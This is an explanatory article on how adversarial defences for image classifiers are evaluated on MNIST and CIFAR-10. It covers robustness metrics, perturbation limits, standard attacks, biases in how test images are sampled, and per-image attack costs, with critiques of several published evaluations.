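# Testing adversarial defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10: sample sizes, attack costs and fair comparison

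## What a robustness test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 measures

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, including special training methods, filters that clean the input and detectors that reject suspicious images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) wrote in *RobustBench* that the literature exceeded 3,000 papers, and complained that it is often unclear which defences improve anything.

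Testers usually score a defence by running an attack on each of a set of labelled test images and counting how many the model still labels correctly. The unmodified image that an attack starts from is called the seed image. Most of these tests use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both, which are small public datasets.

### The two datasets

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. According to LeCun, Cortes and Burges in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, it has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, with pixel values from 0 to 255. US Census Bureau employees wrote half the test digits, and high-school students wrote the other half. The first 5,000 test digits are cleaner and easier to read than the last 5,000.

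CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. There are 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images per class.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 are popular largely because they are convenient. MNIST needs hardly any preprocessing, and the images in both datasets are small enough that an attack remains practical even when it has to run the model thousands of times per image. The other reason is that researchers already use them. UCI's *CIFAR-10* (2021), an entry in a university archive of datasets, notes that CIFAR-10 is widely used as a benchmark for image classification, and researchers need to test a new defence on the same datasets as older ones to compare them.

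A defence's score on one dataset is a poor guide to its score on the other. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls MNIST a much easier task than CIFAR-10 and warns that comparing defences across datasets is difficult. The standard undefended networks used in that paper reach 99.3% accuracy on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Researchers also dispute whether results on either dataset carry over to larger photographs. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that they do not, because gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises. However, easier detection does not help a classifier that has no detector.

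### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(A(x_i)) = y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is a seed image, $y_i$ its true label, $A(x_i)$ the image after the attack, $C$ the classifier and $N$ the number of test images. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

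The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, Dong and colleagues count only images that the model got right to begin with:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(C(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } C(A(x_i)) \neq y_i\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack.

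Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten images with no attack, and an attack then causes it to misclassify three of the other nine. It still classifies six of the ten correctly, so its robust accuracy is 6/10, or 60%. The attack's success rate is 3/9, or 33%. Robust accuracy equals the accuracy before the attack multiplied by the share of attacks that failed, which here is 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6. Subtracting the success rate from 100% gives 67%, which is too high because it ignores the image misclassified before the attack.

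The image that the model misclassified before the attack also counts as misclassified under attack, because Croce and colleagues' definition requires the model to be right for every permitted change, including no change at all. Papers differ in whether they count such images as successful attacks. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) defines an adversarial example as one made from a correctly classified seed, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observes that this requirement varies from paper to paper. Counting every wrong final label as a success would give a success rate of 40% for the ten images above. For a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen wrong label, Dong and colleagues use another convention and divide the number of successes by all $N$ images.

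### How large a change the attacker may make

Without a limit on the change, the test would be meaningless because an attacker could swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The limit, written ε, is the largest change allowed under a norm, a rule that turns the difference between two images into a single number. Three norms are common.

- L0 counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
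- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in every pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root.
- L∞ is the largest change in any single value, however many values change.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one white MNIST pixel black changes the image by 1 in the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.3 changes it by 784 in L0, 8.4 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. An attack can therefore be small in one norm and large in another, so a limit in one does not translate into a limit in another.

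The customary L∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained and tested their models at these values, and others followed. *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adopts both for the stated purpose of comparison with published models. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, fixes 8/255 for its L∞ ranking on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for its L2 ranking. (Some papers keep pixel values on the scale from 0 to 255 and write the CIFAR-10 limit as ε = 8.)

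The limits on noise are meant to keep the true label unchanged. On MNIST, a person can often still read a digit under noise of 0.3, according to Carlini and colleagues, whereas on CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At 0.5, any image can be turned into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess. The present values are still conventions, and *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* calls 8/255 unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the resulting images.

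### The attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the model's loss. The loss grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient with respect to the image shows which direction to change each pixel value slightly to raise the loss. Computing this gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A fixed-limit attack uses it to look for any misclassification within a given ε, while a minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

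**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) as $x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$, which moves every pixel value by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. One step is enough to defeat an undefended model. Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM cut an MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

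The **basic iterative method (BIM)**, also called iterative gradient sign (IGS), repeats the FGSM step many times with a small step size. After each step it clips the image so that no pixel value differs from the seed by more than ε. Kurakin and colleagues described it in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), along with a targeted variant that aims at the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

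**PGD** (projected gradient descent) takes the same steps as BIM but starts at a random point within the limit. A tester can run it from several random starting points and keep any successful result. Carlini and colleagues regard the two attacks as otherwise nearly identical, so running both adds little to an evaluation.

**DeepFool** is an untargeted minimum-distance attack, usually in L2. It treats the boundaries between the model's classes as flat, moves the image towards the nearest one, and repeats both steps from the new position until the predicted label changes.

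**JSMA**, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach, is a targeted attack that keeps the number of changed pixels (the L0 distance) small. It ranks pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's score relative to the other classes, then changes the top-ranked ones heavily. It repeats this until the model predicts the target label or the attack reaches its pixel limit.

**Carlini-Wagner** is a family of three minimum-distance attacks, one per norm, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The L2 version minimises the weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty for not yet having the wanted label, using binary search to find the right weight. However, the rows marked "CW" in the results of Mądry and colleagues refer to a fixed-limit attack, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss function.

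**Query-only attacks** feed images to the model and use its outputs, without access to its gradient. Some, such as the commonly used ZOO, NES and SPSA, estimate the gradient from changes in the model's output probabilities. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label and moves along the boundary between correctly and incorrectly classified images, which takes many more queries.

### What the attacker knows

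In a white-box test the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, so can compute its gradients directly. A transfer test makes adversarial examples against one model and tries them on another. Such examples often fool the second model too, but how often depends heavily on the source model. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on their CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 87.3% with no attack, 50.0% under direct attack, 64.2% on examples from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on examples from a copy trained only on ordinary images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* recommends that anyone proposing a defence show that examples made on an unsecured model fail to transfer. By these figures a defence can lose almost no accuracy in that test and still misclassify half the test set under a direct attack, which is why the same paper also recommends testing with a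 strong direct attack.

The designer of an adaptive attack has white-box access to the weights and also tailors the attack to the particular defence. For example, standard PGD makes little progress against a defence that passes each image through a filter with no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues run the filter as normal on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they treat it as if it returned its input unchanged. This is nearly true of a filter meant to leave clean images alone, so the approximate gradient is good enough to attack with. Carlini and colleagues argue that tests without such adaptation are of very limited use, since the standard attacks and their default settings were developed against older defences.

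### Why the score is only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, and anyone can verify this by checking the model's label for the altered image and measuring the change. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within ε, or the attack may have missed one.

An image is truly robust if no permitted change to it fools the model. Every attack fails on such images, so the survivors of a test include all of them and may also include some that a better attack would have caught. The measured score is therefore at least the true robust accuracy on the tested images.

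Mądry and colleagues show the gap closing on a single MNIST model, trained to resist PGD and tested at ε = 0.3:

| Attack on the same model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The model is the same in every row. Their CIFAR-10 model's accuracy likewise fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This is decent evidence for the models they examined, though they concede that isolated, more damaging points may exist.

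For defences that spoil the gradient, the gap can be nearly as large as the score itself. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand white-box attack. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. They tested four of the seven on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was between 0% and 9%, excluding the effect of any adversarial training added to the defences.

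Computing robust accuracy exactly would remove the doubt, but Croce and colleagues note that this is intractable in general and NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that at least a certain share of images is robust. This bound is often far below the true share, especially when the model was not trained for certification, so RobustBench reports only the upper bound that attacks give.

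How close that bound is to the true value depends on the attack, and attacks seldom use the same settings. They can differ in sample size (n), the number of seed images; in perturbation limit (ε); and in computing budget, the number of forward and backward passes allowed per image. In the table above, the limit stays at 0.3 while the budget grows from one gradient to 2,000. A smaller sample makes a score less precise but doesn't bias it in a known direction. A tighter limit or a smaller budget generally leaves more images correctly classified, so the defence looks stronger than it would with a larger limit or budget.

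## How the set of attacked images is built for each attack

A small sample gives an unbiased score only if the tester draws the images at random. Many testers don't; some take the first 1,000 images in the file, and others discard every image on which the attack failed. Such choices bias the score, and a larger sample chosen the same way usually has the same bias.

To build the set, a tester chooses seed images, picks the wrong labels to aim for if the attack is targeted, runs the attack and decides what to do with the failures. The tester also decides whether to attack the defended model itself or reuse examples made against another model. These choices often differ between attacks whose results appear side by side in the same paper.

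### Choosing the seed images

The simplest choice is to attack every test image. Athalye and colleagues did this for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 defences they examined, although their attacks took between 100 and 10,000 gradient steps per image. Their scores on these datasets therefore don't depend on how images were selected. They used a subset only for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, where they attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images.

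In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) tested a defence that trains a network so that small random noise barely changes the activity of its neurons. They drew 1,024 random test images for each untargeted attack. A random sample can be too easy or too hard by chance, but it isn't biased towards either. They also used the same random seed each time, so every model was tested on the same 1,024 images. An easy sample is then easy for all the models, so it distorts the difference between two models' scores less than it distorts either score.

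A very small random sample can have an uneven mix of classes, which matters because some classes are easier to attack than others. For example, 100 random CIFAR-10 images might include sixteen cats and five ships. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on 100 test images, ten from each class. On CIFAR-10, this exactly matches the class mix of the full test set. They said they used a small sample because the attack requires a lot of computation.

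The small sample gave a reasonably accurate estimate. At a limit of 4 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 0.016, the best two versions of their defended network withstood the attack on 15 and 16 of the 100 images. Athalye and colleagues, whose rule was to use the whole CIFAR-10 test set, list 15% for this defence at 0.015 and could not lower the accuracy claimed for it.

Smaller differences are harder to trust. At a limit of 2, the same two networks kept 73.5% and 66.8% accuracy under the basic iterative method, but the order reversed under Carlini-Wagner, with 27 and 38 images still classified correctly. The iterative results are given to a tenth of a percent, which isn't possible with 100 images, so they must come from a larger set. This design can't show whether the order reversed because of the attacks or the images.

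Taking the first n images in the file lets anyone reproduce the sample without a list of image numbers, and it works if the file is in arbitrary order. The MNIST file is not, so its first n images may not be representative of the whole set.

The first half of the MNIST test file contains digits written by census employees, which LeCun and colleagues describe as much easier to recognise than the students' digits in the second half. A sample of the first 1,000 images therefore contains no digits from the harder half.

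The size of the resulting bias is easy to write down. If a model scores $a$ on the first 5,000 images and $b$ on the last 5,000, its score on the full test set is $(a+b)/2$. The first 1,000 images estimate $a$, so on average the sample overshoots by

$$a - \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

A model that scores 94% on the easy half and 90% on the hard half has a true score of 92%, but it would score about 94% on the first 1,000 images. Using the first 5,000 instead would reduce the sampling error but not the bias. Without an attack the bias is small, because a network with 99.3% accuracy on the full set can score at most 0.7 points higher on the easy half. Accuracy is lower under attack, so the halves can differ by more. The cleanly written digits in the easy half are probably harder to push into another class, so the bias should make the defence look stronger than it is, though a tester would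 have to score the halves separately to learn by how much. CIFAR-10 has no comparable documented split, so using its first 1,000 images is less of a concern.

Many testers also drop the images that the model misclassifies before any attack. *Progressive Defense Against Adversarial Attacks for Deep Learning as a Service* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) does so on the grounds that the attacker did not cause those errors. This is a sensible rule for measuring an attack, but it raises a defence's score because errors on clean images no longer count.

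Attacking only correctly classified images also favours weak models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of 91.15%, 78.46% and 72.69%, and argued that low accuracy would not significantly affect their results because it only leaves fewer seeds to choose from. But if the strongest and weakest networks each withstood an attack on half of their correctly classified images, their robust accuracies would be 45.6% and 36.3%, while both would score 50% on the filtered images. The weakest network would also have been tested on easier images, since the filter removes the 27% that it misclassifies. Using only images that all three networks classify correctly would give them the same seeds, but the score would then measure robustness only on the easier part of the test set.

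### Choosing the wrong labels

For a targeted attack on a ten-class dataset, the tester can pick one wrong label at random, use the label with the lowest predicted probability, or try all nine wrong labels.

Suppose an attacker can push an image into exactly one of the nine wrong classes. A perfect untargeted attack finds that class, and the image counts as fooled. If the tester runs nine targeted attacks and counts each separately, one succeeds and eight fail, so the image counts as 89% robust. Choosing a single target at random also gives 89% on average. If the tester targets only the least likely class, the image will probably count as robust, because that class is usually hard for the attacker to reach.

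Na and colleagues used the basic iterative method, at a limit of 0.3, to attack an MNIST network trained on one-step adversarial images. Accuracy was 60.2% when any wrong label counted as a success and 89.0% when the attack targeted the least likely label. Part of that gap may come from the training, which used one-step examples aimed at the least likely class. Their own best network, trained on the same kind of examples, scored 88.9% and 96.9% respectively.

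Athalye and colleagues conclude that targeted examples make a new attack more convincing, while untargeted ones are a stronger test of a defence, because each is the harder task for the side making the claim. They used random targets on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, and getting a German shepherd labelled as a Doberman shows little about an attack's strength.

Fidel and colleagues ran 1,024 untargeted attacks and 1,017 targeted ones. For the targeted attacks, they drew 113 random test images and aimed each at all nine wrong labels. The targeted sample therefore contains about a ninth as many images as the untargeted one, and the nine attacks on one image tend to succeed or fail together.

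On CIFAR-10, one version of their defence kept 69% accuracy under untargeted Carlini-Wagner and 90% under the targeted version, at an L2 distance of 3. The targeted attack's stricter goal explains some of this difference, and the images seem to explain some too. Their combined MNIST model has 96.22% accuracy with no attack but 99% under one of the targeted attacks. An attack isn't designed to correct a model's mistakes, so the 113 images were almost certainly easier for this model than the test set as a whole.

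In another pair of their results, against the undefended CIFAR-10 network at the same distance, PGD left 29% accuracy when untargeted and only 2% when targeted. The order should be reversed or the results equal, because any example classified as a chosen wrong label is also a valid untargeted example, so a competent untargeted attack should do at least as well. The gap is too wide to be explained by which images were sampled, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial examples.

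### Running the attack and dealing with failures

A run of a fixed-limit attack may or may not produce a misclassified image. Fidel and colleagues keep the images from both kinds of run, so their accuracy figure covers successful adversarial examples as well as images on which the attack failed. Robust accuracy requires including both, because an image that survived the attack is evidence for the defence.

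Minimum-distance attacks have no cap on the change to an image, so they nearly always find a successful example. They are counted as failing when the change they need is larger than a chosen limit. Na and colleagues obtained a successful example for each of their 100 images and then counted these failures. On MNIST, there were 82 for their best network, 46 for the older adversarial training it builds on and none for an undefended network. The tester can change the limit afterwards, so one run gives the score at every limit.

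Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead replaced any image on which an attack failed to fool the undefended network. They drew replacements at random until they had 10,000 successes for each attack. If a network classified too few images correctly to provide enough starting images, they proposed making several adversarial examples from the same image.

The set contains only adversarial images that the undefended network misclassifies, so that network scores 0% on it. The defence searches each image for influential pixels and replaces each one with the average of its neighbours. The reported "defence success rate" is the share of the 10,000 examples that the network labels correctly after this repair. With 100 pixels repaired, the CIFAR-10 ResNet reached 84.26% on FGSM examples, 32.25% on BIM and 21.33% on PGD.

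These are recovery rates, and they can't be read as robust accuracy. Take a model that classifies 90% of clean images correctly, and a filter that repairs half of all successful adversarial examples and does no harm otherwise. If an attack fools the model on 80% of the images it had right, accuracy with the filter is

$$0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = 54\%.$$

If a feebler attack fools it on only 10% of them, accuracy is

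$$0.9 \times (0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5) = 85.5\%.$$

The recovery rate is 50% in both cases because the images on which the attack failed were replaced, so the result no longer reflects the attack's strength. Replacing failures also skews the set towards images that are easy to attack, and each attack skews it differently. At the settings that Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose, FGSM succeeded on 82.79% of their validation images and BIM on more than 90%, so replacement removed more resistant images from the FGSM set than from the BIM set.

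Most of their seeds also came from the training data, because they kept the proportions of the original datasets. This gave 8,333 training images and 1,667 test images for CIFAR-10, and 8,571 and 1,429 for MNIST. A network tends to classify the images it was trained on more confidently than new ones, which probably makes the examples easier to repair. Their tables pool the two groups, so readers can't see the size of this effect.

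### Attacking the defended model or replaying stored examples

A tester can store a set of adversarial examples and run it through any number of models, using one forward pass per image for each model. Every defence is then tested on exactly the same images. The drawback is that the attacker fitted those images to some other model. In the evaluation by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, for instance, the attacks target the network without its filter, so the examples are not designed to get past the filter.

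Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2021), in *Beware the Black-Box*, measured how much this weakens the attack. They attacked nine defences using 1,000 clean images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. In one version, they trained a substitute model on the ordinary training labels, made one set of adversarial examples against it and used that set on every defence. In the other, they trained a substitute for each defence on the labels that defence gave the training images, then made a new set of examples for it. Both versions used the same substitute architecture, attack and perturbation limit of 0.1.

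On seven of the nine defences, the examples fitted to the defence had a success rate at least 20% higher than the stored set. They did somewhat better on most versions of the other two. The stored set did better against one version of a defence that can refuse to give a label, perhaps because the substitute had not learned from refusals. A stored set therefore tends to overstate a defence's strength, even compared with an attacker who never sees the defence's weights.

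Examples replayed from another model sometimes reduce accuracy more than a direct attack does, which is a sign that the direct attack has gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list this among the symptoms of a defence that obscures its gradient, since an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it. Their example is thermometer encoding, which converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under a direct iterative attack and 67% on replayed examples.

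Fidel and colleagues' results show the same symptom, although they conclude that transfer does not work against their defence. Untargeted PGD run directly on their combined CIFAR-10 model left 67% accuracy at an L2 distance of 10, while PGD examples made on the undefended network and tested on the combined model left 22%. The untargeted tests all used the same seed images, so the choice of images can't explain the gap. Their training method deliberately brings the gradients near the training images close to zero, which gives a gradient attack starting there little information about which way to move.

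### A worked case: collaborative multi-task training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, made several of these choices in a single table. Their defended network predicts both the ordinary label and a partner label. They set each class's partner to the class that FGSM examples from it are least likely to end up in. If an attacker changes the ordinary label without also producing the right partner, the system detects the mismatch and rejects the image. The training also includes adversarial examples, so that the ordinary label should resist attack even without this check.

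To test the ordinary label, they trained a substitute network for each dataset on the full training data, made untargeted examples against it and ran them on the main network with and without the defence. They chose untargeted attacks because those examples transfer better. They made 10,000 FGSM examples per dataset, but used only the first 1,000 images of each dataset for IGS, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, citing the heavy computation required. They don't list a set size for JSMA, but their rule for attacks other than FGSM implies 1,000 images.

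The paper doesn't state whether the first 1,000 images came from the training file or the test file. If they came from the test file, all the MNIST images were from the easier half of that file. If they came from the training file, both the substitute and the main network had already been trained on them.

| Accuracy | No attack | FGSM | IGS | DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
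| Images per dataset | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 (implied) | 1,000 |
| MNIST, undefended | 99.4% | 34.3% | 35.4% | 34.1% | 40.8% | 12.6% |
| MNIST, defended | 99.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 91.3% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 78.6% | 61.6% | 50.2% | 63.8% | 11.7% | 8.9% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 76.5% | 68.6% | 62.5% | 71.3% | 52.7% | 10.0% |

The safest comparison is between the undefended and defended figures for one attack on one dataset, because both networks received the same stored images. On MNIST, the defence adds about 60 points against FGSM, IGS and DeepFool, 50.5 against JSMA and nothing against Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, it adds 7.0 points against FGSM, 12.3 against IGS, 7.5 against DeepFool, 41.0 against JSMA and 1.1 against Carlini-Wagner. These gains apply to an attacker who works from a substitute model and knows nothing about the defence.

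Comparing FGSM with IGS is less safe because the FGSM column covers 10,000 images and the IGS column covers only the first 1,000. Both attacks used a limit of 0.1, and on the undefended MNIST network the single-step FGSM appears slightly stronger than the many-step IGS, at 34.3% against 35.4%. But if the 1,000 images came from the test file, where the early digits are easier, they would have raised the IGS figure, which could explain the one-point difference. If the 10,000 FGSM examples included those 1,000 images, Wang, Li and colleagues could, with almost no extra work, have also reported FGSM's score on those images alone.

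IGS, DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner apparently start from the same seed images, but they produce different kinds of examples. DeepFool stops as soon as the substitute's label changes, so its examples lie just across the substitute's boundary, and another network often still classifies them correctly. For Carlini-Wagner, Wang, Li and colleagues required the wrong label's score to beat the correct one's by 40, a large margin that makes the examples transfer much better to other networks. The gap between the two attacks on the defended CIFAR-10 network, 71.3% against 10.0%, reflects these settings at least as much as the merits of the attacks. The abstract's figure of "up to 96.3%" is the DeepFool result on MNIST, the highest of the ten defended scores.

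The defended CIFAR-10 network was 76.5% accurate on clean images and 68.6% accurate under FGSM, so it kept about 90% of its clean accuracy, compared with 97% on MNIST. Wang, Li and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 results match the MNIST ones if they compare each label with the network's own label for the unmodified image. That rule measures consistency, so an image that the network gets wrong in the same way before and after the attack counts in the defence's favour. The 76.5% is also slightly high, because it covers only the clean images that the detector accepted, and the detector wrongly rejected 3.92% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

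To test the detector, they mixed 1,000 Carlini-Wagner examples with 1,000 clean images at each margin setting. Of the images the detector flagged, at least 95% were adversarial on MNIST and at least 75% on CIFAR-10. This percentage, called precision, depends on the proportion of adversarial images in the test set. A detector that catches 95% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones has a precision of 96% when half the images are adversarial, but only 19% when one in a hundred is.

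The direct attack on the defended network used the smallest set of images. Wang, Li and colleagues gave the attacker the network's weights and both of its outputs, and ran Carlini-Wagner on 100 MNIST images at each of nine margins from 0 to 40. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 8% of the images at margin 0 and on none at the other eight margins, compared with 100% at every margin on the undefended network. The researchers report no such test for CIFAR-10.

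This attack has no limit on the size of the change, so its zero success rate is less impressive than it would be under a tight limit. Athalye and colleagues point out that an unlimited attack should always reach 100%, and that a lower figure means the attack is failing to search properly. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defence relies on gradient masking, which denies the attacker a useful gradient but leaves the adversarial examples in place. Running the same attack on all 10,000 test images would have measured the success rate more precisely, but the result would have been no better as evidence of robustness.

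## What each attack costs per image and how cost sets the sample size

Testers who attack only 100 or 1,000 images usually explain that the attack takes too long to run on all 10,000. The running time depends mainly on how many times the attack passes each image through the network. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, but every gradient needs one of each, so the gradient is a convenient unit for measuring running time.

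### Counting the passes

FGSM needs one gradient per image. PGD needs one for every step from every starting point, so running 100 steps from each of 20 starts requires 2,000 gradients per image. BIM has a single start, so it needs one gradient per step.

The L2 version of Carlini-Wagner has loops inside loops. Its optimiser takes many small steps, each costing one gradient. The binary search then repeats the whole optimisation for each weight it tries. If the tester aims at every wrong label in turn, all of this happens nine times:

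$$\text{gradients} = \text{search rounds} \times \text{optimiser steps} \times \text{targets}$$

Nine rounds of 1,000 steps require 9,000 gradients for one target and 81,000 for all nine targets. The published code allows up to 10,000 steps per round by default, which would raise these totals to as many as 90,000 and 810,000.

The other two Carlini-Wagner attacks add another loop. As Xu and colleagues describe them, the L∞ version penalises any change above a threshold, then lowers the threshold and repeats until it finds no solution. The L0 version runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixels that mattered least and repeats until too few free pixels remain for the attack to work. A single L0 example can therefore take as much computation as dozens of L2 examples.

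At each step, JSMA uses the gradient of the target class output and the sum of the gradients of the other nine. Two backward passes are enough to compute these, but simple code makes ten, one for each class, to get the full Jacobian. The original version of JSMA changes two pixels per step. Xu and colleagues' JSMA examples on MNIST changed 4.7% of the pixels, or about 37 of 784, which means about 19 steps and 190 backward passes with the simple code.

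Counting passes understates how much computation JSMA needs, because JSMA also compares pairs of pixels. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs, and a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million pairs of colour values. An ImageNet photograph has about 11 billion, which is probably why Xu and colleagues ran out of memory when they tried JSMA there with 64 GB. Like JSMA, DeepFool uses the gradients of all the classes, but it usually needs only a few rounds.

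Query-only attacks make no backward passes, but they need many more forward passes. The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to nudge each pixel value up and down and compare the outputs. Each gradient then takes two queries per value, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. NES and SPSA use fewer queries by changing all the values at once in random directions. With 50 directions per step and two queries per direction, 100 steps still take 10,000 queries. The Boundary Attack also needs thousands.

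### From passes to running time

Graphics cards process many images at once, so a batch of 100 may take only slightly longer than a single image. If an attack needs $G$ gradients per image, and one gradient for a batch of $B$ images takes $t_B$ seconds, then $n$ images take about

$$T = \lceil n/B \rceil \times G \times t_B$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of batches.

Suppose $G$ is 9,000, and one gradient takes 0.01 seconds for a single image and 0.02 seconds for a batch of 100. Attacking 10,000 images one at a time takes 10.4 days. Attacking them in batches of 100 takes five hours, with the same number of passes per image. Cutting the sample below the batch size saves little time, since ten images take nearly as long as 100.

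Early stopping saves more time on weak models than on strong ones. A fixed-limit attack can stop working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it, but it spends its full budget on every image that resists. Take a PGD attack with a budget of 2,000 gradients that needs ten on average when it succeeds. If it fools 95% of the images, the average cost is

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 2{,}000 = 109.5$$

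gradients per image. If it fools only half of them, the average is 1,005, so a good defence costs about nine times as much to test as a poor one. The tester gets this saving only if the code removes finished images from the batch. Minimum-distance attacks save less, because they keep looking for a smaller change after they succeed.

In *Attack as Defense* (2021), Zhao, Yang and colleagues detect adversarial images by how little computation it takes to attack them again. Most adversarial images lie close to the boundary between two classes, so a further attack succeeds quickly. The detector attacks each incoming image and flags it if the attack succeeds within a few iterations. Zhao, Yang and colleagues first timed JSMA on 100 images from each dataset and found that less robust images took less time to attack. They then switched to counting iterations because the running time varied too much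 with how busy the computer was.

They also compared images using CLEVER, a score that estimates the smallest change that could fool the model. On a single GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016, the untargeted version took about 450 seconds per MNIST image and 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. They used the first 100 test images of each dataset. At the same speed, the full CIFAR-10 test set would have taken 133 days.

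### Published running times

DEEPSEC (2019), a software platform for comparing attacks and defences, lists running times for CIFAR-10 on one GTX 1080. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, calls DEEPSEC's results fundamentally flawed. Errors in an attack's code can also change its running time, so the times are only a rough guide. The last two columns below show the time per image multiplied by the sample size.

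| Attack | Seconds per image | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0017 | 1.7 seconds | 17 seconds |
| PGD | 0.0227 | 23 seconds | 3.8 minutes |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 3.06 | 51 minutes | 8.5 hours |
| OptMargin | 20.5 | 5.7 hours | 2.4 days |
| Box-constrained L-BFGS | 90.7 | 25 hours | 10.5 days |

OptMargin resembles Carlini-Wagner, but it also requires the model to misclassify points around the adversarial image, so it has to evaluate several points at every step. Box-constrained L-BFGS is the oldest attack in the table. It uses a general-purpose optimiser to search for a small change to the image while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. There is no obvious reason why the algorithm would need thirty times as many gradients as Carlini-Wagner, so much of its 90.7 seconds is probably due to the code.

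These times explain why a tester would run FGSM and PGD on the whole test set and L-BFGS on 1,000 images or fewer. The case for a small sample is weaker for Carlini-Wagner L2, which could finish all 10,000 images overnight (8.5 hours), but only for one model and one attack per image. Aiming at all nine wrong labels would take 3.2 days, and repeating that for ten defences would take a month.

Xu and colleagues published a similar list, also measured on a GTX 1080. They used the first 100 correctly classified images from each dataset because some of their attacks took too much computation to run on every image. Where the table gives a range, they aimed the attack at two wrong labels, the next class in the list and the least likely class.

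| Attack | MNIST, seconds per image | CIFAR-10, seconds per image | CIFAR-10, all 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.002 | 0.02 | 3.3 minutes |
| BIM | 0.01 | 0.2 | 33 minutes |
| DeepFool | not used | 0.4 | 1.1 hours |
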